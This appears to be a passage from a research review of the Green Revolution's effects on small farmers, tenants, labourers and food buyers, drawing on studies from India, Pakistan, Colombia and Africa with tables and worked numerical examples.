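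The winners' neighbours gained too. Before the first harvest, the researchers asked farmers which others in the study they talked to about farming. In the subsidised season, knowing winners made no clear difference to a farmer's yield. Over the following two seasons, farmers who knew at least two winners had yields about 50% higher than similar farmers who knew one or none. They also expected more from the package. Farmers had hardly shared or sold any of the fertiliser, so they most likely learned by watching their neighbours' fields. Two-thirds of the farmers in the study had not used fertiliser in the previous ten years.

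The winners' gains in the first year alone were worth $1.80 for each dollar the programme spent. Including the two later years and the neighbours' gains raises this to $19.80. The larger figure is uncertain because 70 percent of the benefit comes through the neighbours, whose gains the study measured imprecisely. For a farmer who knew exactly two winners, the estimated rise in yield is about 70 percent, but the margin of error extends from roughly 15 to 150 percent.

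There is also little reason to expect the same result everywhere. The government had picked "progressive" farmers who had access to shops and markets, and almost half of them used fertiliser on some crop. Only farmers who could pay the $32 were allowed to enter the lottery, yet when winners left their vouchers unused, it was mostly because they could not find the money. A short subsidy can teach farmers what fertiliser does, but it helps much less if they already know and have no cash.

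### Two verdicts on the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa

Ten African governments have adopted larger subsidies for seed and fertiliser since 2003, at a cost of nearly a billion dollars a year. In 2006 the Gates and Rockefeller foundations founded the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), which promotes improved seed, fertiliser and supporting policies. It aimed to double yields and incomes for 30 million small farming households and halve food insecurity by 2020.

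In *Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution*, Wise (2026) judges the whole strategy a failure. He used national statistics for 13 countries where AGRA has worked. Maize yields there grew by 2.1 percent a year in the first twelve years and by 1.5 percent a year in the six years to 2024. In those six years, sorghum yields fell by 5 percent and yields of roots and tubers by 10 percent. Maize subsidies drew land away from traditional crops, and farmers cleared new land instead of getting much higher yields from the land they already farmed. The number of undernourished people has risen by 58 percent since AGRA began.

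AGRA plainly missed its targets. The national figures are weaker evidence that the strategy did no good, because they cannot show what would have happened without it, and Wise himself does not put the blame mainly on AGRA. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine both fell in the later period. Population also grew by more than half in these countries, so the share of people going hungry changed far less than the number. (The Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, which campaigns against the Green Revolution approach, supported his research.)

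Other comparisons are more favourable to subsidies. Carter and colleagues note that cereal yields in the ten countries with large subsidy programmes were about half a ton per hectare above the rest of sub-Saharan Africa before 2000 and 1.1 tons above it by 2017. This does not prove the subsidies worked, since those governments may have done other things that raised yields. Wise cites Senegal, which halved hunger with a more varied set of policies and was not one of AGRA's focus countries. But Senegal is one of those ten countries, so its success is weak evidence against subsidised inputs.

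*Partnership for Inclusive Agricultural Transformation in Africa, Final Evaluation* (Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer test. The Gates Foundation, AGRA's main backer, paid for the evaluation, which covers 2017 to 2021. In several countries the evaluators compared places where AGRA worked directly with farmers with similar places where it did not. This gives better evidence of cause and effect but misses any benefit that reached a whole country, such as a better seed law. They credit AGRA with speeding up policy reforms, increasing the supply of certified seed and bringing farm advice to more villages. MyJoyOnline's *Report commends AGRA for its role in improving Ghana's agricultural sector* gave the favourable findings for Ghana, including improvements in the cassava, rice and maize trades.

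The results for farmers were mixed. AGRA's work raised maize yields in Nigeria, Ghana and Ethiopia, but not in the other three countries the evaluators studied, Kenya, Tanzania and Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso was the only one of the six where the programme led farmers to sell more maize. The programme reached more than 10 million small farmers but missed its goal of raising incomes and improving food security for 9 million. Blair and colleagues think the likely reasons are that farmers still lacked affordable inputs and buyers, and that AGRA spent little on each farmer. Nearly everyone they asked, including seed companies, shopkeepers and farmers, reported an acute shortage of credit.

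## Did small farmers fall behind large ones, and why do the studies disagree?

By 1971, a few years after the first big harvests, some researchers had concluded that India's large farmers were taking most of the gain. Weltagrarbericht's *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report* traces this criticism to Lewis, who wrote in 1970 that large farmers had captured the early benefits, and to Frankel, who wrote in 1971 that the new methods had also widened income gaps and strengthened landowners' political dominance.

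The critics feared that large farmers would adopt the seeds first because they could pay for wells and fertiliser. Their extra grain would lower the price everyone got for the crop, and their demand would raise the price of inputs. They would use the profits to take over their neighbours' land, and once their farms were big enough, they would replace labourers with machines. The agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan examined each of these claims and concluded that the critics were wrong (Ruttan (2002), in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*). The usual reply to the critics is that they looked too early, and that small farmers took up the seeds a few years later.

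That reply is largely right about who planted the seeds. It is harder to say who earned more from them, and the answer changes again if the period studied extends to the end of the century.

### Who planted the seeds, and on how much land

The first surveys supported the critics. Between 1967 and 1970, India's Planning Commission surveyed growers of wheat, rice, maize, sorghum and pearl millet. Farmers with more land were more likely to have planted HYVs, for every crop and in every year. India's agro-economic research centres found the same pattern in 17 of 20 areas, according to Prahladachar, and small farmers were not significantly ahead in any of the 20.

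A few years later the pattern had mostly disappeared. In 1975–76 a national survey of 25,000 farmers found no clear link between farm size and rice area under HYVs in 14 of 17 states. In the wheat districts that the Planning Commission revisited, small farm size may have slowed adoption at first but soon stopped mattering. A new cotton variety in Gujarat also started on large, well-irrigated farms with better-educated owners, but within four years farmers with less land, water and schooling were growing it too.

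An IRRI-coordinated study of 36 rice villages elsewhere in Asia found similar results. Adoption differed significantly by farm size in only one village, and on average small farmers took up the new rice faster than large ones. The exception was a village in Andhra Pradesh where a few people held most of the land. Ruttan accepts that the new seeds tend to reinforce existing inequality in such a place, but he regards the village as unusual.

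Counting adopters can mislead, however, because a farmer who tries the new seed in one corner of a field counts the same as one who plants it everywhere. The economist Surjit Bhalla looked only at farms with irrigation. In 1968–69, 46 percent of the large farms and 34 percent of the small ones grew HYVs. Two years later the figures were 66 and 62 percent, so small farmers had almost caught up. But over the same period, large farmers increased their area under HYVs by 63 percent and small farmers by only 13 percent. Among Bhalla's respondents who used no fertiliser, 48 percent of the small farmers and 6 percent of the large ones gave lack of credit as the reason.

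Large farms may also have had slightly higher yields. Among 28 places in India where farmers grew the new rice, yields were higher on large farms in 17, higher on small farms in eight, and equal in three. Most of the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, and it is unclear whether they allowed for better soil or water. Among 32 of the Asian villages in the IRRI project, only eight had yields that differed significantly by farm size.

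Studies of income disagree about whether inequality among farms rose or fell. One researcher found that it fell slightly in Ferozpur, a Punjab district, between 1968–69 and 1969–70, while another found a marked rise in Punjab. Inequality fell in Aligarh in Uttar Pradesh and in West Godavari in Andhra Pradesh. A researcher who compared four districts found one clear rise, one clear fall and two ambiguous results. Prahladachar declined to draw a firm conclusion, which seems right. Most of these studies also left out the wages that farming families earned on other people's land, which could be a large part of a small farmer's income.

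### North Arcot, ten years apart

The best-known evidence that small farmers caught up comes from North Arcot, the rice district in Tamil Nadu where owning a pump had strongly affected early adoption. In 1973–74 a team from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed households in 11 villages. Official statistics put 39 percent of the district's rice land under HYVs, but the team found only about 13 percent. *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy, 1991) reports that when other researchers returned to the same villages ten years later, HYVs covered more than 90 percent of the rice land.

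Their first return visit, in 1982–83, came during a severe drought that cut the area's rice output to nearly half its normal level. They surveyed again in 1983–84 but could afford to cover only five villages, the ones with the poorest water supplies. The table gives average family incomes in those five villages, in rupees at 1973–74 prices.

| Household | 1973–74 | 1983–84 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
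| Small rice farm (up to 1 hectare) | 1,199 | 2,286 | +91% |
| Large rice farm (over 1 hectare) | 2,764 | 3,268 | +18% |
| Farm without rice | 1,732 | 2,032 | +17% |
| Landless labourers | 935 | 2,102 | +125% |
| Household outside farming | 1,187 | 1,837 | +55% |

On these figures, small farmers gained on large ones, and even the absolute gap shrank, from 1,565 rupees to 982. Rice yields rose from about 1.8 to 2.8 tons per hectare on small farms and fell from 2.5 to 2.2 on large ones.

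The figures are too good to take at face value. Rainfall was 35 percent below average in 1973–74 and 15 percent above it in 1983–84, so incomes would have risen even with the old seeds. The income survey in these villages covered only 15 small farms and five large ones in the first year, and 11 small and 22 large in the final year. It also covered different households in the two years, so a farmer who had lost his land in between would not have appeared among the small farmers.

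The comparison also starts in 1973–74, when most large farmers had already taken up the new rice, so it includes the small farmers' catching up but leaves out much of the large farmers' earlier gain. And 45 percent of the extra income on small farms came from wages, so these families were catching up partly by working for other people.

Hazell and Ramasamy knew about most of these problems and built a model of the regional economy to remove the effect of the weather. In the model, the Green Revolution raised the incomes of farmers and landless labourers by about 30 percent, and those of households outside farming by about 20 percent. They therefore concluded, more modestly than the table suggests, that small farmers and labourers gained proportionally as much as large farmers. The model depends on assumptions about how the local economy works, but it is a better guide than data from five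 large farms in a dry year.

### Khan against Chaudhry in Pakistan

Two Pakistani economists studied the same seeds in the same country and reached opposite conclusions. Khan studied Punjab and Sind, the two main farming provinces. *Wealth Effects of the Green Revolution in Pakistan* summarises his argument that the new technology was beneficial in general but helped large farmers more than small ones. Large farmers planted more of the profitable new varieties and had better access to fertiliser, official credit and tractors.

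Chaudhry (1982), in *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes*, argued that small farmers had gained more. He counted farms under 12.5 acres (5 hectares) as small and those over 50 acres (20 hectares) as large. By the 1972 farm census, each group had sown 52 percent of its wheat land with HYVs. Large farmers had planted the new rice on 47 percent of their rice land and small farmers on only 12 percent, but small farmers were growing more basmati, a traditional fragrant rice. The new rice yielded 70 percent more than basmati but sold for half the price. An acre of basmati therefore brought in about 18 percent more, so a farmer who turned down the new rice was not necessarily losing money.

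Chaudhry also argued that small farmers could use wells and tractors without owning them. Small farms made up 66 percent of all farms but had only 27 percent of the tube-wells and 9 percent of the tractors. Small farmers bought water and ploughing from neighbours, and 79 percent of their cropped land was irrigated, compared with 60 percent on large farms. Khan had stressed official credit, but Chaudhry pointed out that it was a small part of farm lending and that private lenders who charged no interest supplied more than 90 percent of the credit farmers needed.

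His main result comes from Punjab farm accounts, which show that small farms already earned more per acre than large ones in 1965–66 and that the gap had widened by 1970–71. Net income per acre rose from 262 to 581 rupees on small farms and from 132 to 207 on large ones.

The sample was small, as Chaudhry acknowledged, but the difference is large. His evidence on land is less convincing. The share of farmland in the biggest tenth of farms fell from 46 to 41 percent between 1960 and 1972, which he took as proof that large farmers had not taken over small farms. But the figures cover the land people farmed, whoever owned it, and the number of small farms also fell substantially. Chaudhry thought that many small farmers had expanded their farms or found other work, but the census would look much the same if some had been forced out. His point about wells also concerns only output, so it doesn't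 show whether small farmers came to depend on the neighbours who sold them water.

### A U-shape by 1999

Small farms in poor countries have usually produced more per hectare than large ones. Economists call this the inverse relationship between farm size and productivity. One common explanation is that a family puts a lot of work and care into its own plot, while hired workers need supervision.

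If the new seeds favoured large farms, small farms' lead in output per acre should have shrunk, and there were early signs that it did. In Muzaffarnagar, Uttar Pradesh, the slope of the line relating output per acre to farm size flattened from −0.25 in 1955–56 to −0.04 in 1968–69. In Bhalla's national figures, small farms were still clearly ahead between 1968 and 1971, although large farms were raising their output per acre faster.

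Chandio and Bevis (2026), in *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, followed this relationship for almost three decades. They used a survey that returned to more than 5,000 Indian farm households in 1971, 1982 and 1999, and that deliberately included a lot of large farms. In 1971 and 1982, revenue and profit per acre fell steadily as farms got bigger. By 1999 the line had become a U. The smallest farms still did well, the largest had recovered, and farms of around two hectares did worst. (This is per acre. A two-hectare farm can still earn more in total than a half-hectare one.)

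The change in shape is better established than the role of HYVs in causing it. Chandio and Bevis compared districts within the same state and year, and found a more pronounced U where HYVs had spread further. Differences between states, such as Punjab and Bihar, therefore cannot explain the result. But districts with more HYVs may also have had better water or roads, which could have helped large farms in their own right. The economist Amitrajeet Batabyal, who has summarised the research twice, seems to have become more cautious. In *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?* (2025), he wrote that the results strongly suggest that HYVs were responsible. In *What Did The Green Revolution in India Do To Farm Size-Productivity Relationship?* (2026), he called the statistical evidence relatively weak.

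The proposed mechanism is machines and hired labour. As HYVs spread, large farms hired more workers and bought more tractors and irrigation equipment than mid-sized farms did. Foster and Rosenzweig (2017), in *Are There Too Many Farms in the World?*, explain why mid-sized farms might lose out. In detailed records from Indian villages, they found that hiring a worker has a fixed daily cost, however short the job. For a man working a full eight-hour day, that fixed cost makes up more than half the wage.

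Suppose it costs a farmer 100 rupees to get a worker for the day and 10 rupees for each hour of work. An eight-hour day then costs 180 rupees, or 22.50 an hour, while a two-hour job costs 120 rupees, or 60 an hour. The smallest farms avoid these costs because the family does the work. A large farm can keep a hired worker busy all day. A mid-sized farm has slightly more work than the family can do, so its owner either pays the high hourly rate or leaves some of the work undone.

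Machines add to the advantage of the largest farms. A more powerful sprayer costs less for each litre it sprays, but it is only worth using on a big enough area. Foster and Rosenzweig estimate that, with the sprayers then available in these villages, the most efficient farm size was 24 acres (about 10 hectares). The average Indian farm is just over three acres. A good rental market would reduce small farms' disadvantage, as Chaudhry argued for tractors and tube-wells, but would not remove it if the machine suits only large fields.

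Chandio and Bevis also found that where HYVs spread most, farms of less than one hectare were less likely to become medium-sized. They found little sign that HYVs helped farms of one to two hectares expand. The reason is unclear. Higher yields may have made land too expensive for the smallest owners, or a family that could now live on its plot may have had less need for more. If land prices were the reason, the seeds made small farmers better off but also made it harder for them to expand.

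### Why the answers differ

In *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, Freebairn (1995) reviewed 25 years of research to ask which general conclusions it could support and why researchers had interpreted the same technology so differently. Several of the reasons are visible in the studies above.

The studies disagree partly because researchers define a large farm differently. In North Arcot, it meant anything over one hectare, and the large farms surveyed there in 1983–84 averaged 2.4 hectares. Chaudhry would have called nearly all of them small, and their average is close to the size that did worst in Chandio and Bevis's data. Hazell and Ramasamy found that large rice farms had gained less than small ones, but these large farms were mostly mid-sized by Indian standards. Their survey had too few really big farms to show whether those were doing better.

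The year of the survey affects how far ahead large farmers appear. Early adopters had a temporary advantage because they sold bigger harvests before wider adoption lowered grain prices and raised input prices. A researcher who visited in 1969 would have seen large farmers' lead at its widest. Small farmers who adopted later missed those first profitable years, though waiting had some benefits. The first HYVs in North Arcot were vulnerable to pests and diseases, and later ones suited local conditions better.

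But timing cannot explain all of the disagreement. Chaudhry's income figures end in 1970–71, just when the critics were writing, and they already show small farmers ahead. By the same standard, the people who answered the critics also wrote too early, because most of the evidence for catching up dates from before 1985 and the recovery of the largest farms appears only in the 1999 survey.

Researchers also chose different units of analysis. Inside one village, everyone has roughly the same rainfall, roads and market, so differences between large and small farmers tend to be modest. Researchers studying a single village cannot measure the gap between the irrigated wheat districts and the 70 Indian districts whose crop output fell. A small farmer in Punjab could keep up with his larger neighbour while a small farmer in a dry district fell behind both of them. The results also depend on whether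 researchers measure farm income or family income. In North Arcot's five resurveyed villages, net farm income on small farms rose by 52 percent, but family income rose by 91 percent because of wages and other earnings.

### The same percentage and twice the gap

The same data can give opposite answers depending on whether a study uses absolute or relative measures. Suppose Asha earns 1,000 rupees a year from one hectare and Baldev earns 5,000 from five. The new seed doubles both incomes, so Asha earns 2,000 and Baldev 10,000.

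Baldev earned five times as much as Asha before, and he still does. Any measure based on ratios will show no change in inequality. But the gap between them has doubled, from 4,000 rupees to 8,000. Asha is twice as well off as she was, and if the field between their farms comes up for sale, Baldev can outbid her by more than before. (The price of the field will probably have risen too, which takes back part of his advantage.)

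The real studies contain the same ambiguity. If the 30 percent gain in Hazell and Ramasamy's model applied equally to small and large farms, small farmers gained as much proportionally, but the income gap also grew by 30 percent. Average family income across all 11 villages in 1973–74 was 2,028 rupees on small farms and 4,553 on large ones, so the gap would have grown from 2,525 rupees to about 3,280.

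Chaudhry's figures show an even sharper contrast. In the 1972 census, small farms averaged 5.8 acres and large ones 100. On farms of those sizes, the rise in income per acre between 1965–66 and 1970–71 would have been worth about 1,860 rupees a year to a small farmer and 7,460 to a large one. The small farmer's income more than doubled and the large farmer's rose by just over half, yet the large farmer gained four times as many rupees. Chaudhry was right that the technology reduced relative inequality between these farms, but the wider gap in rupees would still be a reason to worry about who could buy land, lend money or pay for an election campaign.

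### What would have happened otherwise?

The deepest disagreement is about what would have happened without the new seeds. Ruttan argues that the critics blamed the seeds for the effects of population growth. When more people depend on the same land, plots get smaller, rents rise, and landowners take a larger share of what the land produces. He argues that this would have happened with the old seeds too, and with less food to go round. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, go further and treat technology that can offset population growth as necessary for having both growth and equity. On this view, a village in 1980 should be compared with how it would have been that year with the same larger population and the old seeds, rather than with how it was in 1965.

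Ruttan also distinguishes the effects of the seeds from those of the machines. Farmers can buy seed and fertiliser in small amounts, and both work better with close attention to the crop, which a family gives more easily than a hired crew. A tractor is a single large purchase and is most profitable on a big farm. Ruttan blames the early spread of tractors in South and South-East Asia largely on governments and international lenders, who made them artificially cheap through subsidised loans and overvalued currencies. Large farmers in the IRRI villages had started buying tractors before the HYVs came, and did not buy them any faster as the new rice spread.

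This is a good argument against the claim that the seeds themselves favoured the rich, but a weaker defence of the Green Revolution as it happened. Ruttan's evidence on tractors covers the spread of HYVs only up to the early 1970s. Chandio and Bevis, with data to 1999, found that where HYVs were more common, large farms mechanised more than mid-sized ones. Farmers may not have needed machines to grow the new seeds, but over a longer period the seeds seem to have made machines more worthwhile for those with enough land to use them.

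The critics can also reject Ruttan's choice of alternative, because few of them wanted farmers to keep the old varieties. They objected to how governments introduced the new ones into villages where a minority already had most of the land, water and credit. The fair comparison for that complaint is the same seeds with land, water and credit shared more equally. Prahladachar comes close to this position when he blames unequal access to inputs rather than the seed.

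Both comparisons are legitimate, but Ruttan's is suited to deciding whether to release the seeds at all, and the critics' to deciding how to release them. By Ruttan's comparison, the case for releasing the seeds is very strong. The record also gives the critics some support. Small farmers kept up in Punjab, where they could usually get water, but in the unequal village in Andhra Pradesh, where they lacked money and had poor access to inputs, they were still behind in 1972.

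## What happened to tenants, farm labourers and people who buy their food?

A farmer who owned even half a hectare could plant the new seed and keep the harvest. But in most of South Asia the bulk of the rural poor were wage labourers, as Osmani points out, and many others farmed land that a landlord could take back at will. Most townspeople grew no grain. The gain could reach these people only through tenancy terms, wages or food prices. Economists call the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as wages or buyers as lower prices "pass-through".

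### Why evict a tenant?

After a field trip to Bihar in the late 1960s, Wolf Ladejinsky reported that owners of improved land increasingly wanted to get rid of their sharecroppers. A hypothetical example shows why. A landlord lets a hectare for half the crop. With the old seed it yields 1,000 kilos, so he and the tenant get 500 each. If he farmed it himself with hired workers, they would take less care and harvest 900 kilos. Their wages would cost him the equivalent of 450 kilos, leaving him with 450, so he keeps the tenant.

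With the new seed, the tenant's harvest is worth 2,500 kilos after fertiliser costs, and the landlord's half is 1,250. Hired workers would produce 2,000, but their wages would rise only to 600. That would leave the landlord 1,400, so he now gains by evicting the tenant.

This result depends on the tenant's share staying at half. If the landlord took 60 percent instead, he would get 1,500 kilos, more than he could make with hired workers. The tenant would get 1,000, twice what he had before. Osmani argues that higher yields alone give a landlord no reason to evict, because his choice depends on which way of farming earns him more. Osmani thinks the seeds favoured tenants, because the new crops needed more careful planting, weeding and watering. A labourer on a daily wage earns the same however well he weeds, but a tenant keeps part of any extra harvest his care produces.

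The evidence for this is limited, but it supports the same conclusion. In the main season for the new rice in Bangladesh, 35 percent of the farmers who grew it rented land from others, compared with 16 percent of those who grew traditional rice. In West Bengal in the late 1970s, landlords often lent their tenants money to grow the new crops, and in nearly two-thirds of cases they shared the costs.

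Tenancy still declined in most of India and Sri Lanka. Osmani attributes much of this to reforms that promised tenants more secure rights, which frightened landlords into taking their land back before tenants could gain those rights. In Sri Lanka, landlords evicted tenants just as much in the wet zone, where farmers had few machines, as in the dry zone, where they had many. In Punjab and Haryana, most of the evictions happened before the new seeds arrived. A legal limit on rents could also lead to evictions. If the law stopped the hypothetical landlord from taking more than half the crop, eviction would again be his best choice.

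Tractors also weakened tenants' position, because one driver is easier to supervise than many labourers with bullocks. Osmani found no firm evidence that this had caused evictions on a significant scale in South Asia. But Ahmad compared tractor farms with bullock farms in Pakistan and found that tractors led to large-scale eviction. Tractor owners took land back to farm it themselves, and bought and rented more. Tube-wells had very similar effects on tenants. This is harder to reconcile with Osmani's view, because the new seeds needed reliable water much more than they needed tractors.

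Small owners were safer, partly because land became more valuable. When poor families sell land, it is usually because they need a fixed sum in an emergency and nobody will lend it to them. A family that needs 1,000 rupees must sell a fifth of a hectare if land costs 5,000 rupees a hectare, but only a tenth if it costs 10,000. Osmani cites a study of 14 villages in the Indian Punjab, where land sales had risen by 7.9 percent a year before 1966–67 and fell by 1.1 percent a year afterwards, even though land prices were rising faster. Many small owners there kept their fields but rented them to larger farmers who wanted more land for their machines, a pattern known as reverse tenancy.

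### More weeding, less ploughing

The new varieties needed more work per hectare. Farmers prepared the ground more thoroughly, weeded more and had a bigger crop to harvest. Because the crop ripened sooner, many could also grow a second one. In Bangladesh, replacing traditional seed with the new varieties could raise labour per acre by 40 to 50 percent. Hired labour rose more than family labour because the extra tasks came when families were already fully occupied.

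Tractors and threshers had the opposite effect. Hayami and Ruttan give figures for Laguna, a Philippine province where the new rice and tractors spread at the same time.

| Rice farms in Laguna | 1966 | 1970 | 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farms growing HYVs | 0% | 76% | 94% |
| Farms using tractors | 26% | 71% | 90% |
| Yield (tons per hectare) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Days of work per hectare, preparing land | 18.7 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
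| Days of work per hectare, weeding | 13.8 | 17.8 | 31.3 |
| Days of work per hectare, all tasks | 88.1 | 92.9 | 106.4 |

Tractors halved the work of preparing the land, but the work of weeding more than doubled, and total work per hectare rose by a fifth. Yields rose twice as much, so each ton of rice took fewer days of work.

In Punjab, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh, the most mechanised Indian states, work per hectare fell. Total farm work still rose because irrigation let farmers grow more crops a year. Demand for hired workers generally rose too, although the jobs became less secure. Ahmad found that tractor farms hired more labour per acre than bullock farms but used fewer permanent workers and more casual ones.

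If the new seeds had required machines, labourers could not have gained work from the seeds without losing some to the machines. Terence Byres, one of the main critics, argued that the seeds did require them, because the new crops created rushes of work at sowing and harvest, and rich farmers would buy machines to finish in time. Osmani replies that studies in South Asia found tractors had almost no effect on yields and very little on the number of crops grown in a year. If tractors were profitable anyway, the likely reason is that governments had made them cheap, as Ruttan also argued.

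Sri Lanka is his best example. In the 1950s a Marxist agriculture minister, Philip Gunawardena, promoted tractors as a step towards collective farming. By 1961–62, about a decade before the new seeds arrived, tractors ploughed 36 percent of the rice land in the main season. Bangladesh, by contrast, adopted the seeds with hardly any tractors.

Recent field experiments also suggest that machines mainly save labour. Caunedo and Kala gave farmers vouchers to rent equipment (*Mechanizing Agriculture Impacts Labor and Productivity*, 2021). Output per acre did not rise significantly, but the farmers' families did less work. Brownstone (2025) studied the drum seeder, a cheap device that lets rice farmers in the Indian state of Telangana skip transplanting, which makes up a fifth of their costs. In villages where a programme offered rentals and training, farmers' demand for labour per acre fell by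 7 percent.

The seeds did not need tractors, though in the long run they seem to have made tractors more worthwhile on large farms. Governments that subsidised tractors reduced what labourers could gain from the seeds.

### Why more work did not always mean higher wages

Wages depend on how many people are looking for work as well as on how much work there is. Hayami and Ruttan report that the farm labour force in South and South-East Asia had grown by 1.0 to 2.5 percent a year over two decades, while arable land grew by about 1 percent a year or less, and much of the added land had poorer soil. They argue that this would have pushed wages down under the old technology, and that the new seeds countered this pressure by raising the demand for labour.

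Osmani turns the contest into a simple condition. If farm output grows by *f* percent a year and population by *p* percent, labourers can expect to gain when

e_d × f > e_s × p

Here e_d is the percentage rise in the demand for labour when output rises by 1 percent, and e_s is the percentage rise in the number of people seeking wage work when population rises by 1 percent. e_d is usually well below one, while e_s is above one because owners whose plots have become too small to live on also seek wage work.

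Suppose population grows by 2 percent a year, e_d is 0.6 and e_s is 1.2. Output must then grow by more than 4 percent a year for labourers to gain anything. If it grew by 3 percent, there would be more grain per person every year, but labourers would become poorer. In Bhalla and Alagh's figures, output grew clearly faster than 4 percent a year in only about one Indian district in six.

By Osmani's rough calculation, the new seeds raised demand for hired labour in Bangladesh by nearly 15 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, but the number of households living on wages rose by 60 percent.

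In the Indian Punjab, output grew much faster than population, and labourers gained. Their real wage averaged 2.67 rupees a day from 1961–62 to 1968–69 and 3.39 from 1969–70 to 1973–74. It fell to 2.54 in 1974–75, when a drought and high inflation lowered real wages all over India. The economist Pranab Bardhan compared that year with 1964–65 and found that labourers' wages had fallen, which critics took as proof that the Green Revolution had failed them. But 1974–75 was a poor year for the comparison, and even then, according to another researcher using the same survey, labouring families' real income per person from all sources was about 50 percent higher than ten years earlier.

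Real wages in the Punjab averaged about 20 percent more in the second half of the period from 1961 to 1977 than in the first. Grain output per person in India's wheat region grew more, by about half in a decade. Migrants from Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh held wages down, but many of them were poorer than the local labourers, so part of the gain went to people not counted in the Punjab figures. In most other states, real wages stagnated or fell.

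Labourers could therefore gain in absolute terms and still fall behind landowners. Hayami and Ruttan accept that the share of India's farm income going to land rose between 1960–61 and 1970–71. They attribute this to population growth and the temporary profits of early adopters. They are probably right that the seeds were not the cause, but landowners still ended the decade with a larger share.

### Cheaper grain

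When the harvest doubles, people do not eat twice as much, so sellers have to lower the price to sell the extra grain. The lower price helps net buyers, the families that buy more food than they sell, and hurts net sellers. Quizon and Binswanger used the same division to study India in *Modeling the impact of agricultural growth and government policy on income distribution*.

Three invented families each eat 600 kilos of grain a year, and the price starts at one rupee a kilo. The labourer's family earns 1,000 rupees a year and spends 60 percent of it on grain. The second family adopts the new seed, which raises its harvest from 2,000 kilos to 3,000 but costs an extra 300 rupees in fertiliser and water. The third farms in a dry region where the seed does not work, and still harvests 1,000 kilos. The table shows each family's yearly gain or loss if the price falls by a fifth, and if it stays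 the same.

| Family | Price falls to 0.80 rupees | Price stays at one rupee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labourer | +120 rupees | 0 |
| Adopting farmer | +220 rupees | +700 rupees |
| Dry-region farmer | −80 rupees | 0 |

When the price falls, the labourer's family gains the equivalent of 12 percent of its income. The adopter still gains, because he has more to sell. The dry-region farmer loses a fifth of the cash he earns from grain. If the price fell by more than about 29 percent, even the adopter would be worse off than before, although going back to the old seed would leave him poorer still.

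Some farmers in dry regions gain when food prices fall. If the third family harvested only 400 kilos, it would have to buy 200 and would save 40 rupees. Osmani says that poor small farmers in South Asia almost always buy more food than they sell, so he doubts that falling prices hurt many of them. The main losers would be farmers with a surplus to sell and no way to raise their yields.

Labourers might not have kept the whole benefit of cheaper food. Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst argued in 1989 that when food becomes cheaper, employers can pay less and still find enough workers. They cited a study in which Indian farm wages adjusted fully to changes in food prices within two years. Osmani replied that the study had controlled for changes in farm output, so it measured how wages respond to general inflation, not to food becoming cheaper because of a better harvest. His objection is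 sound, but it does not show how much of the saving labourers kept.

### Rice in Colombia, wheat in India

In Colombia, where rice was the largest single source of calories, higher rice yields pushed prices down sharply. Scobie and Posada (1976), in *The Impact of High-Yielding Rice Varieties in Latin America*, report that the average yield rose from 1.8 tons per hectare in 1965 to 4.4 in 1975. An overvalued currency discouraged exports, so almost all the extra rice stayed in the country. The real price farmers received fell by 28 percent between 1965–69 and 1970–74.

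*The Impact of Technical Change on Income Distribution* (Scobie and Posada, 1978) compared what happened in Colombia with an estimate of what would have happened without the new varieties. Consumers received all of the net gain. For the poorest income group, the gain was worth 12.8 percent of a household's yearly income, and for the richest, 0.1 percent. The poorer half of Colombia's households had 14 percent of the income but received more than 60 percent of the benefit.

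Colombian rice growers as a group earned less than they would have without the new varieties. Small growers on unirrigated "upland" fields fared worst, because breeders had developed the new rice for irrigated land. They lost a large part of their income, even after counting what they saved on the rice they ate. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because Scobie and Posada had to assume what these farmers earned. These growers numbered only about 6,000 in 1970, far fewer than the people who gained. Upland farms' share of the country's rice production fell from half in 1966 to 9 percent in 1975.

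Mills and shops may also not have passed on all of the fall in the farm price to consumers. The ratio of the shop price to the farm price rose by 25 percent, about twice what Scobie and Posada's model of a competitive market predicted. Scobie and Posada attribute the rest of the rise to a recurring cycle of investment in rice mills and found no evidence of abnormal profits.

Scobie and Posada expected that if Colombia became a regular exporter, later gains would go to growers and foreign buyers. *Tecnologías de mejoramiento de germoplasma que benefician al consumidor* (Sanint and Rivas Ríos, 2000), a study of improved rice and cattle production in Latin America, found that consumers receive 86 percent of the benefit in a closed economy, but that the split is very different in a partly open one.

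India's government deliberately weakened the price channel by buying crops at guaranteed minimum prices, which protects farmers from the drop in prices that a large harvest would otherwise cause. In the example, this moves everyone's results towards the right-hand column, where the adopting farmer gains 700 rupees and the labourer gains nothing. It also protects the dry-region farmer, and it may have encouraged farmers to try an expensive new crop.

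The Indian government gives some of the benefit back by selling subsidised grain to households. Garg and Saxena (2023) estimate in *Distributional Effects of Indian Agricultural Interventions* that the guaranteed prices, subsidised grain and fertiliser subsidy together cost about 1.2 percent of India's GDP. Poor Indian families therefore depended partly on a government programme for cheaper food, which Colombian families got through lower market prices.

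### When a factory came to the village

Labourers are in a stronger position when employers other than local landowners want to hire them. *Agricultural Development, Industrialization and Rural Inequality* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 2003) followed about 240 Indian villages from 1982 to 1999. HYV yields rose by 74 percent over the period. The share of villages with a factory in or nearby rose from 17 to 51 percent, and the number of villagers working in factories rose tenfold. Real farm wages rose by 66 percent.

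They separated the two causes by comparing changes over time in villages where yields and factory jobs had grown at different rates. They estimated that the higher yields alone would have raised wages by 48 percent and the factory jobs alone by 93 percent. Population growth, among other factors, pushed wages back down.

Higher yields raised inequality within villages by 14 percent, because landowners gained from their land as well as from their work. Factory jobs reduced it by 62 percent, because they raised the wages landowners had to pay. Factories also tended to open where wages were low, so they brought more jobs to the villages the Green Revolution had helped least. Without this tendency, the variance of wages between villages would have been 42 percent higher. Consistent with this, Moscona found that manufacturing employment was lower in the districts with the largest farm gains.

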